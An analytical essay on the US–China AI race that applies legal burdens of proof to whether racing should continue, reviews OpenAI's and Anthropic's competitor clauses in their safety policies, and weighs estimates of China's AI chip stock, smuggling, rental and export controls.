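Courts in English-speaking countries use three main standards. *Balance of probabilities* (called preponderance of the evidence in the United States) means more likely than not and applies in most civil cases. *Clear and convincing evidence* is an American standard for civil cases in which a person stands to lose more than money. *Beyond reasonable doubt* is the standard for criminal convictions. Courts generally refuse to put numbers on the two higher standards, but federal judges surveyed by C. M. A. McCauliff for *Burdens of Proof* (1982) gave average answers of roughly 75 percent for clear and convincing evidence and 90 percent for reasonable doubt.

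John Kaplan showed in *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process* (1968) how such numbers follow from the harm done by each kind of error. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91 percent. The racing threshold works the same way. The harm from a false alarm is *c*, and the harm from a missed threat is *b* − *c*, because a government that fails to race against a real threat loses the protection but avoids the added risk. With the figures above, a missed threat is four times as harmful as a false alarm (8 points against 2), which again gives a threshold of 20 percent.

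Each legal standard therefore implies something about how much good racing would do against a real threat.

| Standard | Value of *b* that fits if racers must prove a live threat | Value of *b* that fits if others must prove a lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of probabilities (50%) | 2 × *c* | 2 × *c* |
| Clear and convincing (75%) | 1.3 × *c* | 4 × *c* |
| Beyond reasonable doubt (90%) | 1.1 × *c* | 10 × *c* |

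Requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt of a Chinese threat before racing makes sense only if racing would hardly be worth the risk even against a certain threat. If the United States instead requires that level of proof that the threat has lapsed before it stops, it is assuming that racing would prevent ten times as much harm as it risks. If racing would prevent five times as much harm as it risks (*b* = 5*c*), a lapse should be at least 80 percent likely before the United States gives up racing for good, a slightly stricter standard than clear and convincing evidence. The threshold falls to 60 percent if the catastrophe that racing risks counts double.

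A government can slow down for three months and then look again, but that calculation treats the decision as final. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a somewhat similar case about committing a man indefinitely to a mental hospital, the Supreme Court required clear and convincing evidence but not proof beyond reasonable doubt. One reason was that doctors and family would keep observing the patient and would have repeated chances to correct a mistake. Another was that psychiatric diagnosis is too uncertain to meet the criminal standard, so a state held to it might be unable to commit people who badly needed treatment. Intelligence about a foreign AI program is at least as uncertain, and a government that waited for proof beyond reasonable doubt that the program no longer justified racing would probably never stop.

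A short pause can require even less proof that the threat has lapsed. Suppose a permanent halt would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points but give up 10 points of protection if the threat is real. Racing would then be justified only if the threat were more than 20 percent likely to be real. A three-month halt spent on safety work might reduce the risk by half a point and give up only one point of protection, because the leader would still be ahead at the end. That raises the threshold to 50 percent, so the pause is justified if the threat has more likely than not lapsed.

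This works only if the pause ends while the lead lasts. A three-month lead might be too short, since the leader also needs time to restart. Renewing a three-month pause three times stops work for a year, so whoever renews it has to count the total loss of protection, not just the loss from the latest renewal.

Some parts of racing are harder to reverse than others. A company can cancel a training run, but it cannot recall a model that thieves have copied or whose parameters it has published. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that when better information is on its way, a reversible choice has extra value over an irreversible one. That favours a balance-of-probabilities standard of proof for a brief, renewable slowdown. Clear and convincing evidence is a more suitable standard for steps that would be hard to take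 back, such as lifting export controls on the claim that China has stalled, or handing AI research over to AI systems on the claim that China is still advancing.

### What companies require of themselves

AI companies face a smaller version of the same problem, since each worries that its caution will benefit a less careful competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic both address competitors in their safety policies, with wording that covers American and Chinese companies.

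OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards they require. When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, and it would have to publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

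The clause drew criticism at the time, as Fortune (2025) reported. If several companies had the same clause, one careless release could let all of them lower their safeguards almost to the level of the least careful company. Still, the burden of proof is on the company that wants to loosen its safeguards, and the trigger is a released system, so a rumour about a secret Chinese project would not be enough.

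The framework was changing in 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the framework's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that the model had reached that level, but still linked to the April 2025 revision as the company's framework.

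Anthropic once made a promise that did not mention competitors. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the first version of the policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time.

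Anthropic dropped that approach when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, says that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic thus gave up its unconditional promise because of what competitors might do, while OpenAI's clause requires confirmation that a competitor has acted.

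An appendix to the policy lists cases in which Anthropic still commits to delay. In one, Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". It must then delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In another, there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong safety argument of its own. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, again delaying if necessary.

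If the evidence about competitors is unclear, neither commitment applies. Whoever says that no competitor is close must therefore prove it, and Kuiken and Aschenbrenner would assign the burden the same way between countries. The duty to delay is also easier to end than to begin, since it begins only when Anthropic has clear evidence of its lead but ends once the company no longer *believes* that it has a significant one. Because the clause covers every competitor, proof that China had stalled would not trigger the duty while another American company was close behind.

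The appendix may soon matter. Anthropic intends "highly capable" to correspond to its threshold for automated research. It can meet that threshold by observing or expecting a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. The company did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold by itself. If a model that does meet it is imminent, whether Anthropic must delay that model will depend on the evidence about competitors.

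Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it could also pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate, even if the appendix did not require one, and it has since done so. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) renews his call for a slower pace. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), part of Amodei's answer to the objection about China is that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company postponed the public release of its latest model and limited its employees' use of it. Amodei said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January.

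## Counting the rival's computing power

Anyone who has to prove whether China's program has stalled will probably start with chips, because they are the easiest AI input to count. A researcher can memorise a new training method, and a thief can copy a finished model onto a few disks, but a large AI effort needs tens of thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies can design and make the best ones.

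Most of those companies report to shareholders, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates sales from earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' coverage. The supply of parts limits how many chips can be sold, so researchers can also track memory and other components, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) does. Customs offices record servers crossing borders, and big data centres are easy to spot.

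These methods work less well for China than for the United States. The Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch AI's data to compare AI data centres across countries, and advised readers to treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds. Those figures cover only verified systems, and China's data on its computing infrastructure are opaque.

### Adding up the chips

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, adds up chips from four sources. Its figures are in H100-equivalents and mostly run to the end of 2025.

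| Source | Estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese manufacturers | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Remote rental | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| **Total** | **2.8 million** | **1.8–4.8 million** |

The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable because the sellers are public companies. Nearly half of it comes from the H20, a chip that Nvidia weakened to comply with American export rules. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, but each does so little arithmetic that together they count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents.

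Huawei supplied about 1.25 million chips, more than three quarters of the domestic total, and nine smaller Chinese companies supplied the rest. ChinaTalk took many of these numbers from company reports but doubts that the chips perform as well as their makers claim.

For smuggling in 2024, ChinaTalk used an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that around 140,000 chips were smuggled into China (CNAS, 2025). ChinaTalk counted each of these as a full H100, although some were probably older and weaker. For 2025, it added 312,000 H100-equivalents from its own simulation. The simulation had previously produced an estimate of 240,000, which rose by 30 percent after prosecutors accused people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware.

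Rental is the largest item and the least certain. Chinese companies can use chips in foreign data centres over the internet. ChinaTalk simulated the total from known projects, many of them in Southeast Asia, with an allowance for undiscovered ones.

The range for the total is probably too wide. Its ends are almost exactly the sums of the four low ends and the four high ends, so the true total would reach either end only if all four estimates were badly wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, a 90 percent range would run from roughly 2.2 to 4 million. ChinaTalk is confident only that its total is right to within an order of magnitude.

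### Why China has 5 percent of the world's chips, or 14

In the same month, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power, less than any of the largest American cloud companies did. ChinaTalk's total is about 14 percent of Epoch AI's estimate of the world total, 20 million H100-equivalents.

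Epoch AI's and ChinaTalk's figures are compatible. Epoch AI counted only the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese customers had bought openly, leaving out smuggled and rented chips. Applying the same limits to ChinaTalk's numbers removes most of the difference.

| What counts as China's | H100-equivalents | Share of world |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips, openly bought | 1.16 million | 5.8% |
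| The same, plus other Chinese makers | 1.36 million | 6.8% |
| The same, plus smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 9.1% |
| The same, plus rented chips | 2.84 million | 14.2% |

The highest figure is the best guide to what China can build now, since smuggled and rented chips can do the same calculations as any others. Ownership is a poor guide to what an AI company can do. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, and a count by ownership would make OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have very little computing power.

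The lower figures are more relevant to how much computing power China could keep if the United States cut it off. By ChinaTalk's numbers, smuggling and rental supply 52 percent of the total. Using a different method, Rhodium Group calculates that stopping both, along with licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, would double the American advantage in 2027 from sixfold to twelvefold. Those channels must therefore supply about half of what Chinese firms could otherwise use.

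### Checking the total against demand

A day after publishing its count of chips, ChinaTalk published a companion article in which Nick Corvino estimated how many chips China would need for the work its AI systems do. His calculation has four steps.

1. Serving users takes 237,000 H100-equivalents running around the clock. This covers chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, video generation and surveillance.
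2. Chips that serve users are busy only about 55 percent of the time, so China must have deployed about 431,000 of them.
3. Training takes 298 million chip-hours a year. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80 percent utilization, that requires another 128,000 chips, for a total of about 558,000.
4. Many more chips are in transit, in reserve or waiting for installation. Corvino assumes that only 20 percent of the whole fleet is in use at any moment, and dividing 558,000 by 20 percent gives 2.8 million.

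The last step divides by 20 percent, which multiplies the answer by five. Corvino based the 20 percent on conversations and on the range of 10 to 30 percent that others in the field propose. The total would be 1.9 million at 30 percent and 5.6 million at 10 percent.

The estimate also seems to count some idle chips twice. Corvino defines the 20 percent as the share of all chips working at a given moment, but the 558,000 already includes chips waiting for requests and chips idle between training runs. Only about 271,000 are working on average, 237,000 of them serving users and 34,000 training models. Dividing 271,000 by 20 percent gives 1.4 million, half the published figure.

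The match between the two ChinaTalk articles is weak evidence that China has 2.8 million chips. The two writers did not compare results until they had finished, so neither adjusted his number to fit the other's. But almost any plausible chip count would have matched the demand estimate at some utilization rate between 10 and 30 percent, and Corvino acknowledges that both articles could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

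Corvino's figure of 558,000 is more useful because it does not depend on the 20 percent. It suggests that China is unlikely to have much less than half a million H100-equivalents, though it also rests on guesses. He is least confident in the 45,000 units he assigned to government surveillance, military and industrial uses. To estimate the computing power used for training, he started with the computing time that DeepSeek disclosed for one of its models and raised it by half, because he assumed that Chinese laboratories understate what they use.

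### Estimating what smugglers hide

Researchers have to estimate chip smuggling from the cases that come to light. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about as much computing power as xAI, a leading American AI developer, had at the time.

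Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips by two methods. For the diversion estimate, it started with allegations from indictments and press investigations, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total for accusations that may be false or exaggerated and for chips that may never have reached China, then scaled it up for undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000. For the resale estimate, it multiplied the number of dealers inside China by the volume each handles and added an allowance for buyers who don't use a dealer, which gave 700,000. The two estimates are similar, as they should be, since a smuggled chip has to leave a legal supply chain and also reach a buyer.

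The agreement is stronger support here than in ChinaTalk's case because the methods use partly different evidence. It still does not independently confirm the other published estimates, because Epoch AI took some of its assumptions about dealers from CNAS, whose estimate for 2024 was also ChinaTalk's starting point. If CNAS misjudged the size of the market, the error probably affected both Epoch AI's and ChinaTalk's estimates.

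Most of the uncertainty about the number of smuggled chips comes from the detection rate, the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists have found. Epoch AI's central value is about 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 80 percent in the main text and 10 to 60 percent in a footnote. If 100,000 smuggled chips are known, a rate of 80 percent implies a total of 125,000, and a rate of 10 percent implies a million. Epoch AI chose its central value partly by comparison with tax evasion and corporate fraud, of which investigators detect about 25 and 33 percent, respectively. The comparison is a sensible starting point, but nobody knows whether chip smuggling is detected at a similar rate.

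There are also few known smuggling cases, and two of them account for almost 90 percent of the alleged total. Courts have yet to rule on most of the allegations, and an acquittal or another large indictment could change the smuggling estimate substantially. The effect on the estimate of China's total computing power would still be limited. Replacing ChinaTalk's smuggling figure with the low end of Epoch AI's range would put China's share of world computing power at 13 percent, and the high end would put it at 20 percent.

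Trade statistics offer a check on smuggling that does not rely on detected cases. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Epoch AI, September 2026) that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference consisted entirely of AI servers, it would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the price Epoch AI used for the Supermicro case. Some of those chips may already be in the list of known cases, so the 180,000 should not be added to the 660,000.

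Gaps like this can have innocent causes. In *No Red Flags*, written for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) note that China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it is shipped. A Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia therefore appears in China's figures as an import from Taiwan, but not in Taiwan's as an export to China. The trade category also includes ordinary servers, which need no licence. They still think AI chips make up a meaningful part of the gap, because servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than ordinary ones.

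SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would power more than a million of them. Newer chips would provide more computing power for the same electricity. The figure falls within Epoch AI's range, but it covers almost another year of smuggling, and SemiAnalysis keeps much of the supporting data for paying subscribers. The estimate is a good reason to suspect that the 660,000 figure is now out of date, but the evidence isn't strong enough to replace it.

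### Rented chips and the official total

Estimates of rented computing power vary even more. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a range from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The low figure comes from reports of particular Chinese companies renting from particular providers. For the high figure, King started with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide and subtracted sales to China, sales to companies that do not rent out chips, and what American AI laboratories use. That left about 9 million for anyone to rent.

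The 9 million figure thus measures everything on the market, and Chinese companies would have had to rent all of it to reach that number. King thinks the true figure is probably near 670,000. ChinaTalk's estimate of about a million is higher but of the same order. ServerNews' more recent *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, which relayed a South China Morning Post report in October 2026, also puts rented capacity at about a million H100-equivalents in 2026 and projects 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That projection came before the United States restricted overseas rental in November.

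Analysts also disagree about whether Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large-scale training. ChinaTalk thinks they probably cannot, because of the delay in sending data between China and foreign data centres. A reader replied that distance should not matter much for training, and that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle. The reader seems to be right about distance. During training, chips exchange most of their data with others at the same site, so engineers in Beijing can supervise a cluster in Malaysia without slowing it down. Leaving rented chips out of an estimate of China's training capacity could therefore make the estimate too low.

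Another reader of the ChinaTalk article quoted a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. An H100 performs about one petaflop with 16-bit numbers and two with 8-bit numbers, so the official total equals 1.6 million H100s if the officials counted 16-bit operations, or 0.8 million if they counted 8-bit ones. ChinaTalk's figures for chips inside China, including smuggled ones, add up to 1.8 million. That is close to the 16-bit figure but more than twice the 8-bit one, so if the officials counted 8-bit operations, perhaps they left many chips out.

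### Newer counts

Several organisations published new figures in the second half of 2026, which differ for the same reasons as the earlier ones. An October study summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated from customs records that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China made itself. The study counts chips by location, so its figure for China is closest in method to the 9 percent that ChinaTalk's figures give excluding rental.

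Epoch AI's shares imply that the United States has about seven times as much computing power as China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, says nine times. King counts only the computing power each country owns, and expects China to have less than a twentieth of the American total in 2026. Anyone quoting one of these ratios should say whether it includes rented and smuggled chips, because including them can more than double China's share.

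### Who uses the chips, and how well they work

A national total does not show who controls the chips or what they are used for. If the 2.8 million chips are scattered among dozens of companies, possibly none has enough for the largest training runs. If the government pooled them, China would have several times the computing power xAI had at the end of 2025. China might pool its chips when the United States does not, which Parrack treats as a serious objection to relying on the American advantage.

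Chips can also move between tasks without appearing in any customs record. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the example of a company that uses 66 percent of its computing power to make its models more capable when it is developing at full speed, and 20 percent when it is holding back. Across the whole Chinese fleet, those shares would equal 1.8 million and 560,000 H100-equivalents, with no change in the number of chips. Counting chips can therefore help show whether China is able to race, but it is nearly useless for showing whether China has chosen to.

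A country's best model may also not reveal a shortage of chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect a whole ecosystem more easily than an individual training run. A country short of chips can still give its strongest team what it needs, while other companies run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers. One excellent Chinese model therefore doesn't show that China has plenty of chips, and China may be able to train a dangerous model even if its AI services have long queues.

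H100-equivalents are an imperfect unit because they measure peak arithmetic, while a chip's usefulness also depends on how fast it can access its memory and exchange data with other chips. The H20 counts as about 15 percent of an H100, but according to ChinaTalk it is arguably better than an H100 at serving users, because Nvidia gave it unusually fast memory. Counting each H20 as a full unit for that purpose would raise China's total from 2.8 million to about 4.1 million. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes a newer index that accounts for memory and connections. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by that index, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit computing power.

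Other errors make the count too high. Huawei's chips may run slower than their rated speed. ChinaTalk's total includes chips that have burned out, and Nvidia will not repair smuggled chips. Nobody outside China has measured these losses, so any adjustment for them would be a guess.

### How much computing a frontier model needs

Even an exact count would not reveal what China could build, because better algorithms let a laboratory produce the same model with fewer operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave new evidence of this on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. He added that algorithmic progress had contributed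 more than anything else to the growth in what models can do in recent years. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of the models had used far fewer operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as the initial training.

China has easily enough chips for a run of that size. If an H100 achieves 40 percent of its peak 16-bit speed, 10<sup>26</sup> operations take about 69 million chip-hours, or 32,000 H100s running for 90 days. Those 32,000 chips are about 1 percent of ChinaTalk's total for China and a quarter of the chips that Corvino assigned to training. By Epoch AI's central estimate, the smuggled chips alone could carry out 20 such runs at once.

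Chips may still matter, however. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, notes that a statement about "most" of Anthropic's models leaves room for the largest ones to have used more computing power. He guesses that a bigger model, whose training Anthropic has postponed until January 2027, would take about 1.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations. That would occupy 480,000 H100s for 90 days, nearly four times the number of chips Corvino estimates China uses for training. China could manage it by moving chips from other work, but that would take effort, and outsiders might notice.

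A Chinese laboratory would also need Anthropic's methods to match Anthropic's efficiency. It could copy or steal some of them, but discovering new ones takes many experiments, and a figure for the final training run leaves out the computing power those experiments use. Kaplan still thinks computing power may be the most important resource for AI research. Parrack expects its importance to grow, because a country with more chips can run more automated researchers and test more of their ideas at once. The American advantage in chips is therefore much better evidence that China cannot overtake the United States through automated research than that China cannot reproduce an existing American model.

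According to backslashN, Anthropic's disclosure is bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, since a dangerous project might fit into a smaller one. It should also make analysts more careful when estimating what Chinese models cost to train. If outsiders overestimated the computing power behind Claude, Corvino's decision to raise DeepSeek's disclosed figure by half may have made that figure less accurate.

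### What count would support "stalled"

Chips are evidence of a stall only when compared with what the feared capability requires. Let *N* be the number of H100-equivalents a country would need to reach that capability with today's methods, let *K* be the rival's stock, and let *g* be the factor by which better methods reduce the requirement each year. If the stock stays flat, it becomes sufficient after

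ln(*N*/*K*)/ln(*g*) years.

Nesov guesses that new training methods in 2026 gave about a threefold gain. With *g* = 3 and two invented values for *N*, the stall would last this long:

| Chips needed today | *K* = 2.8 million | *K* = 4.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 14 months | 8 months |
| 50 million | 31 months | 26 months |

Nobody knows *N*, the number of chips needed for AI that can take over AI research, and the answer depends more on *N* than on the exact number of Chinese chips. If *N* is 10 million, then even if China's stock of chips did not grow, it would justify confidence for only about a year. If a Chinese laboratory could build such AI with 500,000 chips, China already has enough, and a lack of chips cannot be stalling it.

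Someone who has to prove a stall should use the high end of the range for *K*, including smuggled and rented chips, and count the whole national stock, since the government could concentrate it. The high end would have to stay flat for at least a year, because smuggling takes a long time to surface and a count that has been flat for six months may be missing the smuggling from those months. The Supermicro indictment describes shipments from April and May 2025, and ChinaTalk was still revising its estimate in response to the case the following spring.

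Whether China has stalled depends on its absolute amount of computing power, not its share of the world total. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the world's stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, though You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that sales since 2024 have grown more slowly, at about 2.5-fold a year. At those rates, a flat Chinese stock would fall from 14 percent of the world total to between 4 and 6 percent in a year, even though China would have as many chips as before and better algorithms would have made each one more useful. A falling share can still support the separate claim that China is too far behind to matter.

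As of December 2026, the absolute number of chips does not appear to be flat. Nanos and colleagues value this year's suspicious server shipments at $11 billion or more, several times the gap that Juniewicz found for Malaysia over the previous two years. If the new American restrictions work, 2027 could be the first flat year. The high end of counts made with the same methods would then have to stay below about 5 million chips throughout that year, and someone would have to show that the feared capability needs several times that many.

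## Judging the rival's future supply of chips

Whether China's stock of chips stays flat in 2027 depends on how many the US government lets it buy, how many the Chinese government lets in, how many Chinese factories make and how many smugglers deliver. This supply limits what China could do in a year or two. It is harder to judge than the present stock, which limits what China can do now, because either government can change the supply at short notice.

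### American controls since 2022

In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to sell China the best AI chips and the equipment to make them. The rule covered chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with versions that exchanged data more slowly but did AI arithmetic just as fast. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the data-exchange test so that the rule would cover those versions too, and Nvidia designed the much weaker H20 to fit under the new limits.

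The Trump administration halted H20 sales to China in April 2025 by requiring a licence, then reversed the decision three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Later that year Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, which does arithmetic more than six times as fast as the H20. From January 2026 officials reviewed H200 applications one by one, and the government collected a 25 percent tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States.

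The administration changed direction again on 16 November, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that issues export licences, filed a rule that took effect three days later. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, which would need ten years to complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Data centres already above it have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts buyers headquartered in the United States.

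By early December, Nvidia's newest chips remained off limits to China, and licensed H200 sales had stopped. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping H200s to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

Her announcement is weak evidence about 2027. In late August Nvidia was forecasting no data-centre revenue from China (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*), yet it sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the quarter that ended on 25 October.

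### Why Beijing turns chips away

China has also limited its own imports. In July 2025, about two weeks after the United States allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China to resume, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip. Officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying it.

Chinese authorities were nearly as reluctant to admit the H200. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China let in the first deliveries case by case in August. American licences allowed each buyer up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland, as James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting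 Beijing's approval, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks Beijing wants to create demand for its own chip industry, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). An observer could mistake its refusal of American chips for restraint, since a government afraid of advanced AI might also refuse the chips that train it. But such a government would have no reason to prefer Chinese chips to American ones.

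The conditions Beijing attached to buying the H200 support Feldgoise's explanation. Officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers for training models but should give priority to Chinese chips for running them. A government trying to hold back frontier models would have restricted H200s for training and allowed them for running models.

Whatever the motive, turning chips away leaves Chinese companies short of computing power. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier. But Beijing could end much of this shortage by issuing import permits, and a rival that can do that has not stalled for lack of chips. If the report from Hong Kong is right, approving those chips would add 600,000 H100-equivalents, a third of what ChinaTalk counted inside China at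 the end of 2025.

### How China makes its own

Beijing's policy will succeed only if Chinese factories can eventually replace the chips it rejects. Making an AI processor takes three main steps.

1. **Fabrication.** A factory prints circuits on a silicon wafer and cuts it into rectangles called dies. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, uses older machines and prints the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and allows more errors.
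2. **High-bandwidth memory.** An AI processor needs memory that can supply data as fast as it calculates. Manufacturers stack memory dies and connect them with thousands of vertical wires. Two South Korean companies and one American company dominate this business, and the United States restricted sales of such memory to China in December 2024. The Chinese company CXMT is trying to replace them.
3. **Packaging.** A factory mounts the processor dies and memory stacks on a base that connects them. Huawei's Ascend 910C combines two processor dies with eight memory stacks, and a mistake at this stage can ruin all ten parts.

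Each manufacturing step loses some output because its *yield*, the share of products that work, is below 100%. In a simple model, a die of area *A* has no defects with probability e<sup>−*AD*</sup>, where *D* is the number of defects per unit of area. A standard wafer holds about 80 dies of 6.5 square centimetres, roughly the size of Huawei's. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 42 dies work, enough for 21 processors with two dies each. At 0.2 defects, only 22 work, enough for 11 processors. Manufacturers can use some faulty dies by switching off the damaged parts, so actual yields are higher than the model predicts.

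Let *G* be the number of good processor dies, *M* the number of memory stacks and *y* the packaging yield. The number of finished 910Cs is then

*y* × the smaller of *G*/2 and *M*/8.

Suppose, with invented figures, that China has 2 million good dies and 4 million memory stacks, that each processor needs eight stacks, and that 75 percent of processors survive packaging. China could then finish 375,000 processors. Because memory limits output, another million dies would not increase it, but another 2 million memory stacks would raise it to about 560,000.

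Erich Grunewald, an AI policy researcher, thinks China probably has plenty of processor dies but too little memory. He expects domestic chip production to grow substantially in 2027 and 2028 as CXMT makes more memory. If he is right, a new SMIC factory would matter less in the short run than an improvement in CXMT's yield.

### A forecast for 2026 and what followed

Grunewald forecast that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, with a 90 percent range from 150,000 to 600,000. The B300 is a newer Nvidia chip with about 2.5 times the peak 8-bit speed of an H100, so his central estimate is equivalent to about 800,000 H100s. One campus that Oracle has been building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, will house about as much computing power. Grunewald calls his estimates rough, and they exclude rented chips.

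| Source | Forecast, in H100-equivalents | Evidence by December |
|---|---|---|
| Legal H200 imports (60%) | 480,000 | Probably under 200,000 on the mainland |
| Huawei chips made in China (25%) | 200,000 | No firm count |
| Smuggled chips, and Huawei chips made abroad through proxies (15%) | 120,000 | Possibly 600,000 smuggled |

Nvidia's revenue and Beijing's import policy suggest low legal imports. At $20,000 to $35,000 a chip, $2.4 billion buys 70,000 to 120,000 H200s. Beijing could approve fewer than 200,000 in total, according to a July report that AsiaOne cites.

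The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong are hard to reconcile with that revenue, because together they imply a price of only $4,000 per chip. Perhaps Nvidia recorded most of those sales elsewhere, or the chip count is too high. If the stockpile is real and counts as Chinese, legal purchases exceeded the forecast.

The smuggling figure comes from the $11 billion of suspicious server shipments that Nanos and colleagues identified this year. At the price Epoch AI used for the Supermicro case, $11 billion would buy about 600,000 H100-equivalents if every server held AI chips, though some probably did not.

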